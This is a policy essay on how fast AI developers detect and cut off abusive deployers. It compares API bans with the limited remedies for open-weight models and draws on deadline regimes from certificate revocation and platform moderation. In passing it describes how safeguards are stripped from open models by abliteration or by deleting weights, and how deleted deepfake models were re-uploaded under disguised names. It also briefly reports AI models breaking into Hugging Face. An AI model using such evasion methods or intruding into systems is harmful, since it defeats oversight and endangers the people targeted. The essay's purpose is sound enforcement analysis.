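Developers publish far more about how many accounts they ban than about how quickly they ban them. Anthropic reported on its transparency page that it banned about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. It received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans.

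These figures include ordinary users of Claude as well as businesses. Most of the banned accounts probably had nothing to do with deployers, and a single fraud network can run thousands of them. Anthropic reversed about 3 percent of the bans that people appealed, but the error rate across all bans could be different, because many people who lose an account wrongly may not appeal and some who lose one for good reason will.

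OpenAI publishes reports on groups it has caught misusing its models. In October 2025, it said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. The reports explain what each group was trying to do and often judge how much the model helped. OpenAI usually says in them that it banned the accounts, without giving the dates needed to calculate how long it took.

OpenAI also counts the reports of child sexual abuse material it sends to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for them. It sent about 75,000 in the first half of 2025, compared with fewer than 1,000 in the same period of 2024. The increase could reflect more abuse, more users, new features for uploading images or better detection. The counts don't show whether OpenAI was finding the material sooner.

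Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers changed many of the questions and added new companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that every company became more secretive. They found that companies were especially opaque about how people use their models after release and what effects this has.

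The Index asks how a company enforces its usage policy and how often. A company could answer both questions fully without disclosing how quickly it acted. For example, it could describe its warnings and suspensions and report that it suspended 500 businesses in a year, without saying whether they had been breaking the rules for a day or a year.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires many services that host users' content to publish the median time they take to act on notices of illegal content. A model developer could publish the same figure for complaints about deployers, along with the median time from an account's first known violation to its suspension and the share of suspended customers the developer later found using another account.

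Developers have some reasons to be careful about publishing enforcement times. Exact dates for a particular case could help an attacker work out which request led to detection. Medians for a whole year would reveal much less, and a developer could leave out categories with only a few cases. Embarrassment is probably a stronger deterrent, because a developer that published a detection time of several months would look worse than a competitor that published nothing.

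### Why the known cases can mislead

Publicity changes how quickly a company acts. Journalists were already writing about FoloToy's bear when OpenAI suspended the company. A parent who had sent OpenAI the same evidence privately might have waited much longer. The one-day cut-off shows how fast OpenAI can act when the offender is obvious and the press is covering the case, so it is a poor estimate of how long enforcement usually takes.

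The cases that developers choose to publish have different biases. Espionage by a foreign state is more interesting than a marketing company sending spam, but it also takes longer to investigate, so published cases may make enforcement look slower than it usually is. Companies may also prefer to publish their successes, which would make enforcement look faster. Six cases are too few to show which bias is larger.

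Counts of banned accounts don't show how long the misuse lasted before each ban. Suppose two developers each ban 1,000 abusive accounts in a year, but one bans each account after one day of misuse and the other after 100 days. Their transparency reports would show the same number, although the first developer allowed 1,000 account-days of misuse and the second allowed 100,000. A rise in bans is also hard to interpret, because it could come from better monitoring or more abuse.

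Every figure omits misuse that nobody has found, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose ten deployers start abusing a model on 1 January. The developer catches six after ten days and two after 100 days, and never catches the other two. A report published on 1 March would give an average detection time of ten days, because it could include only the first six.

By the end of the year, the average for the eight detected cases would be 32.5 days. If the two undetected deployers were still active, the average for all ten would be about 99 days and rising. The developer's figures in both reports would be accurate but would cover only the deployers it had caught.

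Outside researchers can't watch accounts on a private API the way they watched phishing sites. With the developer's permission, though, they could open test accounts that imitate known kinds of abuse and measure how long each one lasts. They would then know the starting date of every case, including the accounts the developer never found.

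## What a developer can do when the weights are public

A developer can cut off an API customer because every request passes through computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and either can refuse the next one. A deployer that has downloaded a model's weights can run the model without contacting the developer, so the developer has no account to suspend, no key to cancel and no traffic to check. The weights keep working whatever the developer decides, and anyone who has them can pass on a perfect copy.

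Recalling a model after release is close to impossible. In March 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown requests to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model. It gave up as the copies spread and people contested the requests, as Henderson and Lemley recount in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024).

Some deployers that use open models are easier to cut off because they pay another company to run the model for them. That company can cancel their keys, as any API provider can, but the deployers can then download the same model and run it elsewhere.

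### Ending the licence

Open models usually come with a licence, and the developer can declare that a deployer has lost it. Developers of open models often write prohibited uses into the licence. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) examined the rules of 30 developers, 12 of which publish the weights of their main models, and counted 127 different prohibited uses, from harassment to plagiarism.

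Revoking a licence makes further use a breach, but it doesn't stop the software from running. The developer also has to know who the deployer is, which is difficult if the deployer got its copy from someone else.

California nevertheless sets a deadline for revoking a licence. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, makes certain developers put hidden marks in AI-generated content and requires their licensees to keep that feature working. If a developer discovers that a licensee has disabled it, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The deadline is much shorter than AB 621's 30 days, but the developer has to do much less to meet it. It could comply by emailing the licensee, even if the altered model kept producing unmarked images.

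Some licences don't restrict how a model is used. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open models of 2026, under the MIT licence, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That licence allows any use, including ones Z.ai might dislike.

### Suing over the terms

A developer that has identified the deployer could sue, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that it would win, at least in the United States.

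A software licence normally relies on copyright. Copying the program without permission is illegal, so a user who breaks the conditions of that permission can infringe the copyright. If the weights aren't copyrighted, users don't need permission to copy them. Henderson and Lemley think the weights probably aren't copyrighted, because US copyright requires a human author and an automated training process sets the weights. Even if a court treated the engineers as authors, the weights work as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright doesn't protect procedures.

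A developer could argue instead that the weights contain its training data. But most developers took that data from the internet and don't own it. When sued for copyright infringement, they also tend to argue that their models rarely or never store copies of the training data.

Contract law might still help, because a promise can be binding even without a copyright. However, some US courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright doesn't protect. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so it may not cover someone who got the weights from a friend or a copycat site. Henderson and Lemley expect little help from laws against hacking or breaking digital locks either.

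As of 2024, no developer was known to have sued to enforce its responsible-use terms. Developers had obvious cases to bring, because licences for the image model Stable Diffusion forbid harassment and people were using it to make sexual deepfakes. Some developers are among the world's largest companies, so the cost of a lawsuit would hardly deter them. San Francisco's case against nudification websites involved misused open models, but it was brought by the city rather than the models' developers.

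Supporters of these licences can argue more modestly that a company with lawyers and a reputation will usually obey a term even if a court might not enforce it. Klyman points out that a use policy is legally binding in form, unlike the advice in a model's documentation, and considers such policies an early and influential kind of self-regulation. Standard licences also spread the same rules widely. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face carried Meta's Llama 2 licence by early 2024.

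Klyman also found that developers rarely explain how they enforce their policies, and warned that strict enforcement could shut out researchers. Henderson and Lemley share that worry and object to terms that restrict competition. They would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid. In the meantime, responsible-use licences probably do some good with careless deployers but very little with malicious ones.

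A licence can also influence what a website hosts without a court case. Hugging Face once took down a model that made China's president, Xi Jinping, appear to sing. A co-founder said it broke the terms of the software it was built on, which ruled out political purposes. But 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* found that the site still hosted similar models of Joe Biden.

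### Asking a sharing site to remove the file

Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, can each delete a file that breaks their rules. This stops new downloads from that site but doesn't affect copies people already have.

The best evidence concerns deepfakes. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai labelled "Celebrity", nearly all of them meant to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. People had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. Some of the people depicted weren't famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

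Most of these files are LoRAs, small add-ons that teach a general image model something new, such as one woman's face. Making one can take as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a computer with a powerful consumer graphics card. Even if a site removed every such file immediately, people could still make new ones at home.

Hugging Face had stricter rules than Civitai and fewer deepfake models. It banned content published without the consent of the people shown, while Civitai mainly restricted the sample pictures on its own pages. Hawkins and colleagues counted 1,884 deepfake models on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face among about 15,000 variants of two popular model families. They concluded that Hugging Face probably removed models only after complaints. Civitai seems to have been more active against child abuse material. It said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed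 to produce it, and the researchers found no models there for making realistic images of minors.

In May 2025, two and a half years after the first "Celebrity" model appeared, Civitai banned models of real people. It cited new laws and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. It then deleted at least 50,000 models.

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to prepare, and some users used it to share a program that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that more than 5,000 had reappeared there by July. That is about a tenth of the number Civitai had deleted, not counting copies on private computers or other sites.

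The copies had names like "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. Users looked them up on a separate website by their old name, old address or digital fingerprint (a code calculated from a file's contents). Researchers at the University of Zurich had a list of the fingerprints. Hugging Face could have used such a list to block exact copies, although changing a file slightly would change its fingerprint.

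Civitai's ban still made these models harder for casual users to find, and the deletions probably prevented many downloads. But the advance warning helped the people most determined to keep the files, just as a warning can help a malicious API customer.

Hugging Face was slower. In July 2025, after investigations by 404 Media and by Transformer, in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, it removed some of the tools they had found. Almost a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many others, including more than a dozen aimed at political figures that one user had uploaded. Most of the uploaders Transformer had identified in 2025 still seemed to have accounts. Banning them might have achieved more than deleting files, because a few users upload many of the models. One Civitai user had uploaded 975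 of the models that Hawkins and colleagues counted.

Hugging Face has been equally inconsistent with hacking tools. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for "offensive cyber". That file had been online for eight weeks at most, because Z.ai hadn't yet published the original weights in mid-August. In November the site still hosted another GLM-5.3 without safeguards from the same uploader, as well as other people's models advertised for hacking.

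### Asking a host to stop running the model

A host can do more than a sharing site because it can stop a model that is already in use. Hugging Face is itself a host, since its "Spaces" let visitors use a model in a web browser without downloading it. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a test of the most popular image-editing Spaces by the European nonprofit AI Forensics. Seven of the top nine undressed a woman in an image in response to a plain six-word request. Only 3 percent of the tools AI Forensics audited had any moderation.

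Hugging Face could switch off a Space or require a filter on it. Pressure on a host has worked before. OctoML ran Civitai's image generator on Amazon's servers, and OctoML's executives had said that some of the images could count as child pornography. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that OctoML added a filter after 404 Media investigated. But the filter applied only to images made on Civitai's website, and users could still run many of the same models on their own computers.

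The largest language models are harder to run at home. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 160 gigabytes, so holding them requires seven graphics cards of the 24-gigabyte kind that can train a deepfake add-on. Most people who want to use such a model at full speed will therefore rent computers, and the rental company can cut them off.

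The model's developer would have to report abuse to the company hosting the model like any other outsider, through the slow procedures that cloud providers use for websites, and it would have no logs of its own to offer as evidence. Even if the report succeeded, the deployer could move the weights to another host.

### Holding back later versions and adding safeguards

A developer can refuse to publish its next model, or sell access to it only through an API. This puts pressure on an abuser whose business depends on improvements, but the abuser can keep using the old version or switch to another company's open model. Either choice also affects every honest user.

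Before releasing a model, a developer can remove dangerous material from its training data, train it to refuse harmful requests and test the result. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, then let anyone download them. Two weeks may be enough to fix some of the software flaws the model can find.

Refusals are easy to remove. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal workings can determine whether it refuses a request. Removing that part, called abliteration, makes a model much more likely to answer. Other researchers cited by Henderson and Lemley disabled safeguards by deleting only 3 percent of a model's weights. In September 2026, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 with its safety restrictions removed, and the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

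Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may work better, because a user would have to teach the model what it never learned. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, says it filters unsafe content this way. People still produced hundreds of deepfake versions of Stable Diffusion, because they needed to add only a few photographs. Researchers are also working on models that resist modification. Henderson and Lemley expect these methods to make tampering harder, though someone with unlimited resources could always succeed.

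### Who answers for a modified model

Someone who removes a model's safeguards can undo work the law required of the original developer. Williams and colleagues proposed requiring original developers to reduce this risk, and adding duties for modifiers only where the danger remained unacceptable. They thought a single rule for all modifiers would work badly because modifiers are so numerous and varied.

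The EU imposes a provider's duties on very few of those who modify general-purpose models. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, the duties normally apply only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Abliteration uses far less than that.

The EU code of practice therefore applies mainly to the original developer. Its reporting rules probably cover an attack that used a modified copy of the model, at least if the changes were small. But the developer has no traffic to search, so it will usually have to learn from the police, the press or researchers that its model was involved, and the reporting deadlines don't start until it does.

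New York's RAISE Act is even less likely to apply. Its fines for failing to report apply only to large companies, so a hobbyist who uploads an uncensored model faces none. Those companies must report some harmful unauthorised changes to a model's weights, but the MIT licence authorises all changes, so the rule would hardly ever cover a modified copy of a model like GLM-5.3. A developer with a stricter licence could have more to report, because removing safeguards in breach of the licence might count as an unauthorised change and start the 72-hour reporting period.

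Legislators can also ban harmful tools directly, as Henderson and Lemley would prefer. The UK has passed a law against distributing tools for making sexual deepfakes, but it hadn't taken effect by June 2026. Such a law would give Hugging Face a reason to remove these files whatever their licences allowed.

### Where a banned deployer can go

Open models are now good enough to replace closed ones for many kinds of misuse. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

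In August, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known software flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. Closed models have improved since then, so the best open models are probably still some months behind overall in late 2026.

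Models with public weights can also be cheaper to run. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as the leading American models it rivalled in June.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found that attackers were using security-testing software together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency added that the weaknesses the attackers exploited weren't new. Developers can close the accounts that supply illegal resellers, but they can't cut off attackers who use open models.

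This limits what a fast API cut-off can achieve. In the extortion example, the developer disabled the deployer's keys on 20 April. Suppose the deployer then rents a server and has an open model working by 22 April. The developer has ended its own part in the crimes, but the extortion continues. Some deployers would need less than two days. FoloToy's bear already let its owner switch to another company's model through a web page.

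The benefit of acting sooner depends on how much worse the replacement is:

harm avoided = time saved × (harm rate with the closed model − harm rate with the replacement)

If a deployer can extort ten companies a month with the closed model and seven with the open one, cutting off its access to the closed model a month sooner spares three companies rather than ten, because the deployer can switch to the open model. If the open model works equally well, the earlier cut-off spares none. In both cases, the deployer loses two days setting up the replacement.

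### The case for open weights

Safeguards that hinder criminals can also block legitimate requests from their victims. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to help analyse its logs, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI* describes how the episode fed into a debate in Washington over whether to restrict open-weight AI.

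Open models also let a hospital or law firm keep confidential data on its own computers, which avoids the dispute over what a developer may store. Specialists can adapt a model for tasks its developer knows little about. A business that runs its own copy can't lose it to a mistaken suspension, a government order like the one against Fable 5, or a quarrel between competitors. Public weights make both these benefits and the abuse possible, so it is hard to see how a developer could prevent the abuse without losing the benefits.

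### Whether cutting off the strongest models still matters

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models have nearly caught up with restricted ones like Claude Mythos. If so, restricting access achieves little. Uren also argues that governments are right to tell organisations to prepare for attacks.

Abusers' behaviour suggests that cutting off API access still matters when open models are available. The NCSC found attackers using illegal API resellers even though they could download open models for free. Some may want to avoid setting up a server, but others presumably want the better model. MiniMax, too, quickly switched much of its copying to the newest Claude model. An API developer can also warn victims of the misuse it sees, as Anthropic did in the espionage case, but it can't see misuse of a model running on an attacker's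 own server.

A lead of a few months is valuable if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the strongest models can find, and cutting off attackers quickly still matters during that time. Speed matters much less for sexual deepfakes, because open image models can already make them and a better model adds little.

A developer that detects misuse too slowly can lose the whole benefit of its lead over open models. The hacker or group that used Claude against Vietnamese organisations did so for nine months, longer than the gap AISI measured. If an attacker started with the best closed model and kept access for that long, then by the time the developer closed the account, the attacker could download an open model about as good as the one it started with.

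## Choosing a deadline that can be met

The few AI cases with known dates are not enough to establish how quickly developers could routinely cut off deployers. Companies in other fields have worked for years under mandatory deadlines of between one hour and seven days. Their experience is a better guide, although the evidence is patchy.

### Website certificates: 24 hours or five days

A website certificate is a file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. The companies that issue certificates must revoke, or cancel, faulty ones. The customer then has to install a replacement, or browsers may refuse to open the site. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of issuers and browser makers, sets the deadlines for revocation. Browser makers enforce them because they can stop trusting all of an issuer's certificates.

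The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* give an issuer 24 hours to revoke a certificate if, for example, someone has stolen the certificate's secret key, or if the issuer can't rely on its check that the customer controls the web address. If the issuer gets evidence that a customer has misused a certificate or seriously broken the contract, it should revoke the certificate within 24 hours and must do so within five days. The five-day limit covers the situation most like that of a developer with an abusive deployer.

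DigiCert, a large American certificate issuer, missed the 24-hour limit in July 2024. DigiCert (2024) explained that since 2019 its systems had sometimes failed to add an underscore to a code that customers use to prove they control a web address. The company considered the practical risk negligible, but any fault in that check triggers the 24-hour limit. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers* reported that the fault affected 83,267 certificates and 6,807 customers.

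DigiCert warned customers on 29 July that it would revoke the certificates within 24 hours. Many didn't see the message in time and some took it for phishing, according to the company's public incident report, *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024). Most had no software for replacing certificates automatically. The next day one customer, Alegeus Technologies, obtained a court order protecting its certificate before DigiCert could respond. DigiCert then extended the deadline for everyone to 120 hours. It missed the original deadline for all 83,267 certificates but had revoked them all by the evening of 3 August.

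BTW Media reports that DigiCert likely counted some sound certificates among those, because its records didn't adequately show which customers had included the underscore.

Other issuers have missed the limits too. *Mozilla News*, a briefing from the maker of the Firefox browser, reports that 25 of the 136 compliance incidents open at some point between January and 20 May 2024 were late revocations (Wilson, 2024). In 2020 Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, had to revoke more than 3 million of them but had revoked 1,706,505, at most 57 percent, by the deadline (Unmitigated Risk, *Exploring Requirements for Timelines Certificate Problem Reports and Revocations*).

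The largest failure came from a copying error. In 2025 Microsoft PKI Services, which issues Microsoft's certificates, reported that one of its policy documents misdescribed a technical setting. About 75 million valid certificates therefore broke Microsoft's own policy, and Microsoft had five days to revoke them. Revoking them all at once would have produced lists of revoked certificates that exceeded 600 megabytes, too big for some software to read. Microsoft planned to spread the revocations over almost six months, by which time many of the certificates would have expired.

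Preparation and automation seem to help. In April 2026 SSL.com revoked 1.7 million certificates within 24 hours, according to the forum post *EJBCA* (Wayne, 2026), which credits the company's plan for mass revocations. SSL.com's own notice, *Compliance Update* (2026), gives no figures, but it says the affected certificates had all come through an automated system and customers could replace them immediately. Automation may therefore have helped as much as the plan did. Other issuers have continued to miss deadlines. The Chinese issuer SHECA, for example, missed one in October 2025 and gave itself eight more days (wangjiatai, 2025, *SHECA*).

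This evidence is unusually detailed, because issuers publish dated reports of their failures and outsiders question them in public. But it doesn't include a success rate, since revocations that go smoothly don't produce incident reports. The evidence also shows that a strict rule can force issuers to cancel certificates that pose no obvious danger. In 2026 HARICA, a Greek issuer, forgot to update a date in its own policy after Google's Chrome browser postponed a technical change (HARICA, 2026). HARICA then had to revoke certificates that Chrome still allowed. After a second error, some customers had to renew certificates they had just replaced, according to CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026).

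### Unlawful posts in Germany: 24 hours or seven days

Germany's Network Enforcement Act required social networks with more than 2 million users to remove illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, or seven days in complex cases. Companies risked fines of up to €50 million, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *German Companies Report on the Implementation of New Hate Speech Law* (2018). *Reading between the lines and the numbers* reports that the government passed the law after attempts at self-regulation failed.

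The companies' first reports, covering early 2018, suggest that they usually met the 24-hour limit. YouTube met it for nearly 93 percent of the content it had to block, according to Digiday. Twitter received 264,000 complaints, acted on 11 percent of them and took longer than a day in 637 cases, about 2 percent of its removals. Facebook received only 1,704 complaints and removed 21 percent of the content. It took more than a week to remove 24 items, about 7 percent of its removals.

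These rates count only posts that the companies decided to remove. If a company wrongly rejects a complaint, the illegal post stays up but never counts as late. Before the law, investigators working for the German government had reported 200 illegal posts to each company. Facebook removed 31 percent within 24 hours, YouTube 82 percent and Twitter none, according to the Counter Extremism Project. That test also counted posts the companies wrongly left up, so its results can't be compared directly with the later figures to measure the law's effect.

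Critics feared that companies would delete lawful posts to avoid fines. HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, concluded from the first reports that whether this happened "depends on who you ask". The companies rejected most complaints, so they weren't deleting everything people reported, but that doesn't show whether the posts they removed were unlawful. The later reports didn't settle the question. In the first half of 2022, Twitter removed 14.3 percent of 829,370 reported items. HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, considered the data too limited to judge the quality of moderation.

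The evidence on speed is moderately strong and comes from the companies themselves, while the evidence on wrongful removal is weak. YouTube stopped applying Germany's Network Enforcement Law in August 2023 because the EU's Digital Services Act takes precedence, according to Google's *Removals under the Network Enforcement Law*.

### Terrorist content in the EU: one hour

Since June 2022, a national authority in the EU can order a company that hosts users' content to remove terrorist material within one hour of receiving the order. Authorities had issued 349 orders by the end of 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Removal of terrorist content online, Member States have issued 349 removal orders*. That is an average of about 19 a month across the EU, although the number rose after the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023.

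A one-hour deadline is feasible because the authority has already made the decision, as with the US government's order on Fable 5, and tells the company where the material is. A developer investigating an anonymous deployer has to find the misuse and make the decision itself before it can act.

The number of orders doesn't show how often companies met the one-hour deadline. *EU Terrorist Content Online Regulation*, a dataset of the companies' own reports, warns that each company defines its figures differently, so adding them up wouldn't give a reliable rate either. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found, from research and expert interviews, that moderation by authorities and platforms can fall disproportionately on Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right material often gets less scrutiny. The agency's finding doesn't establish how often the one-hour orders lead to wrongful removals.

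### The staff a deadline requires

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has 100,000 deployers, and 100 of them misbehave. Its detector catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, so staff have 95 true alarms and 999 false ones to review. At half an hour each, the reviews take 547 hours. One of the misbehaving deployers runs a service that makes 2,000 abusive images a day.

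| Deadline | Eight-hour working days available | Reviewers needed | Abusive images if the service runs until the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 69 | 2,000 |
| 7 days | 5 | 14 | 14,000 |
| 30 days | 21 | 4 | 60,000 |

The total work is the same in each row, but a shorter deadline requires more people working at once. Cutting the deadline from 30 days to seven takes ten more reviewers and prevents up to 46,000 images from this one service, or 4,600 per extra reviewer. Cutting it from seven days to one takes another 55 reviewers and prevents up to 12,000 images, or about 220 per extra reviewer. If one deadline had to cover every kind of misuse, a week would make much better use of reviewers than a day.

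The table covers the case in which all the alarms arrive at once, as they might when a developer switches on a new detector or when a trick for evading its safeguards spreads. If they arrived evenly over 21 working days, there would be about 52 a day, and four reviewers could meet even the one-day deadline. Having enough staff for a normal week, as DigiCert presumably did, therefore doesn't show that a developer can meet a deadline in a crisis.

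Better detection can reduce the number of reviewers needed by more than a longer deadline can. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of honest deployers instead of 1 percent, there would be 195 alarms, and 13 reviewers could check them in a day. But if the rate stayed at 1 percent and each review took two hours, which is plausible for a case with several accounts, the one-day deadline would require 274 reviewers.

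None of these deadlines affects the five misbehaving deployers that the detector missed. If each of them also made 2,000 images a day, they would produce 300,000 in a month. Certificate issuers partly address undetected faults by making certificates expire sooner. The CA/Browser Forum (2025) is cutting their maximum life in stages from 398 days to 47. A developer could likewise make API keys expire after a few weeks. This would eventually lock out someone who stole a key, but a malicious deployer would renew its own.

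### Setting deadlines by severity

A developer can act on the worst cases within a day without reviewing every alarm that quickly. Suppose 120 of the 1,094 alarms concern child abuse material, a hacking attack in progress or a threat to life. Eight reviewers could check those on the first day and finish the rest by the ninth working day. If the rule allowed one day for the most serious cases and two weeks for the others, the developer would need eight reviewers instead of 69, provided that software or a quick first check could sort the alarms correctly.

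The certificate rules show how severity tiers can go wrong. An underscore that posed almost no risk had a 24-hour limit, while proven misuse has a five-day limit. This makes some sense, because an issuer can confirm its own technical fault but has to investigate a customer's conduct. But it means issuers must sometimes act fastest on the least harmful problems. In March 2026 the CA/Browser Forum (2026) discussed a separate timeline, or no revocation at all, for some mismatches between certificates and an issuer's own documents.

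A law on AI misuse should set the deadline according to the harm being done. One day would suit immediate danger, and a week would suit other deliberate abuse. A deployer with a lawful product and weak filters could have 30 days to fix the filters if the developer blocked the harmful function in the meantime. By that standard, AB 621's 30 days are too long for a site that exists to make deepfakes. OpenAI's usual seven days after a warning are reasonable for a careless deployer but too long for an extortionist.

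### Suspending first and reviewing afterwards

If the developer in the example suspended every flagged deployer immediately, it would stop 95 abusers and cut off 999 honest businesses. With 14 reviewers, the average honest business would wait about two and a half working days for review, so together they would lose roughly 2,400 working days of service.

A second check can make immediate suspension much fairer. Suppose it catches 90 percent of the abusers flagged by the first detector, wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest businesses, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. Suspending only customers flagged by both checks would stop about 85 abusers and cut off 50 honest businesses. Nine reviewers could look at all these cases the same day. The two checks might be a classifier and an outside complaint, because two classifiers trained on the same data would probably make the same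 mistakes.

The law should let a developer meet the deadline for stopping misuse by suspending the deployer, and should set a second deadline for reviewing the suspension. Without the second deadline, the law would add to the developer's existing incentives to suspend quickly and correct mistakes slowly. If the developer has a day to stop severe abuse, the law could allow two working days to decide the deployer's appeal.

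Some members of the public who commented on DigiCert's incident report thought the company should have been stricter. One argued that DigiCert would have avoided the whole affair by revoking the certificates before telling anyone. But Google's Chrome team accepted that customers faced real difficulties with major implications for critical infrastructure. Preparing those customers in advance is a better answer. Since March 2025, Mozilla has required certificate issuers' contracts to make customers cooperate with revocation deadlines, as Wilson (2025) explained in *Mozilla News*. An AI developer's contracts could also require the fallbacks that O'Brien and colleagues recommended for critical services.

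### What starts the clock

DigiCert filed its first report of the fault at 2:17 am (UTC) on 29 July, but counted its 24-hour deadline from 10:36 pm, when it had listed the affected certificates and was notifying customers. It finished in just under 120 hours by that count, but more than 137 hours after the first report. An outsider had asked about the codes several weeks earlier, but DigiCert's first investigation found nothing wrong.

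One commenter pointed out that an issuer could delay its own deadline by taking longer to find the last certificate. A developer could do the same if its deadline started only when it had traced the account. To include the time spent tracing, the deadline should start when the developer receives a complaint that names the service and includes evidence, or when its own monitoring raises an alarm above a set level, whichever happens first.

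It would be unfair to start the deadline whenever anyone complains, because some complaints are too vague to investigate. The outsider who wrote to DigiCert, for example, didn't identify any certificates. The Forum's rules deal with this by giving the issuer 24 hours to investigate a report and send preliminary findings to both the customer and the complainant. A developer could have the same duty to answer the complainant, who could then supply whatever was missing. But the developer should be allowed to delay telling a deployer that may be malicious.

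If an abuser has several accounts, each account needs its own deadline. Anthropic took up to ten days to find the accounts in the espionage campaign, so it could not have met a one-day deadline for all of them. A more realistic rule would require the developer to suspend each account within a day of finding it and to keep searching for others. If the complaint reaches a company that doesn't control the account, that company should have one working day to forward it to a company that might.

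### Exceptions for the police and others

AB 621 allows an extension of its deadline for the sake of a police investigation only if a court approves. Court approval guards against abuse of the exception but may take days. A law with a one-day deadline could instead accept a written request from a named senior officer and require a court to confirm it within a week. The request should state when it expires and what the account may still do. If the account is used to make sexual images of real people, for example, the developer might let its owner log in but block new images.

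The DigiCert case shows the risk of improvising exceptions. The court order covered one certificate, but once DigiCert made an exception for one customer, many others claimed exceptional circumstances too. Its staff couldn't examine the claims in time, so on 1 August it postponed revocation for every customer that hadn't reported replacing all its certificates. DigiCert later said it didn't know how many of the claims were justified.

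Before any incident, a developer should decide which deployers qualify for extra time and record what would break if it cut them off. Each exception should cover only the deployer that needs it, so if a court protects one company, the deadline should still apply to everyone else.

### Timed drills

In July 2025 certificate issuers voted almost unanimously to require every issuer to keep a plan for mass revocations and test it each year, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025). Mozilla had already adopted a similar rule and also requires an outside assessor to review the plan, according to its *CA/Root Store Policy Archive*.

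These drills vary in realism. Let's Encrypt (2026) invented a fault, stopped issuing certificates in its test system and planned to revoke the affected ones there, but left customers' real certificates alone. At D-Trust (2026), a German issuer, employees played outside participants. A draft Mozilla policy proposed a tougher test, in which issuers would each year revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates within five days (Wilson, 2024, in *MRSP 3.0*).

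A developer could run drills with the same test accounts that would help outside researchers measure detection, if the accounts used harmless material and only a few managers knew about them. It could then time each part of the exposure, including any return under another name. It should run some drills on a weekend, when the staff it needs may be harder to reach. DigiCert took 20 hours to list the certificates and notify customers, partly because the only team with proper access to the certificate data wasn't readily available when it found its fault.

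The drill should also involve the real cloud providers. If the developer's employees stand in for the providers, as D-Trust's did, nobody will find out if a provider takes three days to answer.

### Records an auditor should ask for

The auditor, not the developer, should choose the cases to examine. The sample should include complaints the developer rejected, since the German figures show how a company can report high punctuality without counting them. For each case, the auditor should ask for the original logs and messages as well as the summary. Useful records include:

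- **Case times:** when the first known abusive request, the first alarm or complaint, the tracing, the decision and the cut-off happened, with time zones.
- **Rejected complaints:** what evidence each one contained, who rejected it and why.
- **Workload:** how many alarms were waiting and how many reviewers were on duty each day, especially on the busiest days, at weekends and on holidays.
- **Mistakes:** how many suspensions the developer reversed, how long each one lasted and how many people lost service.
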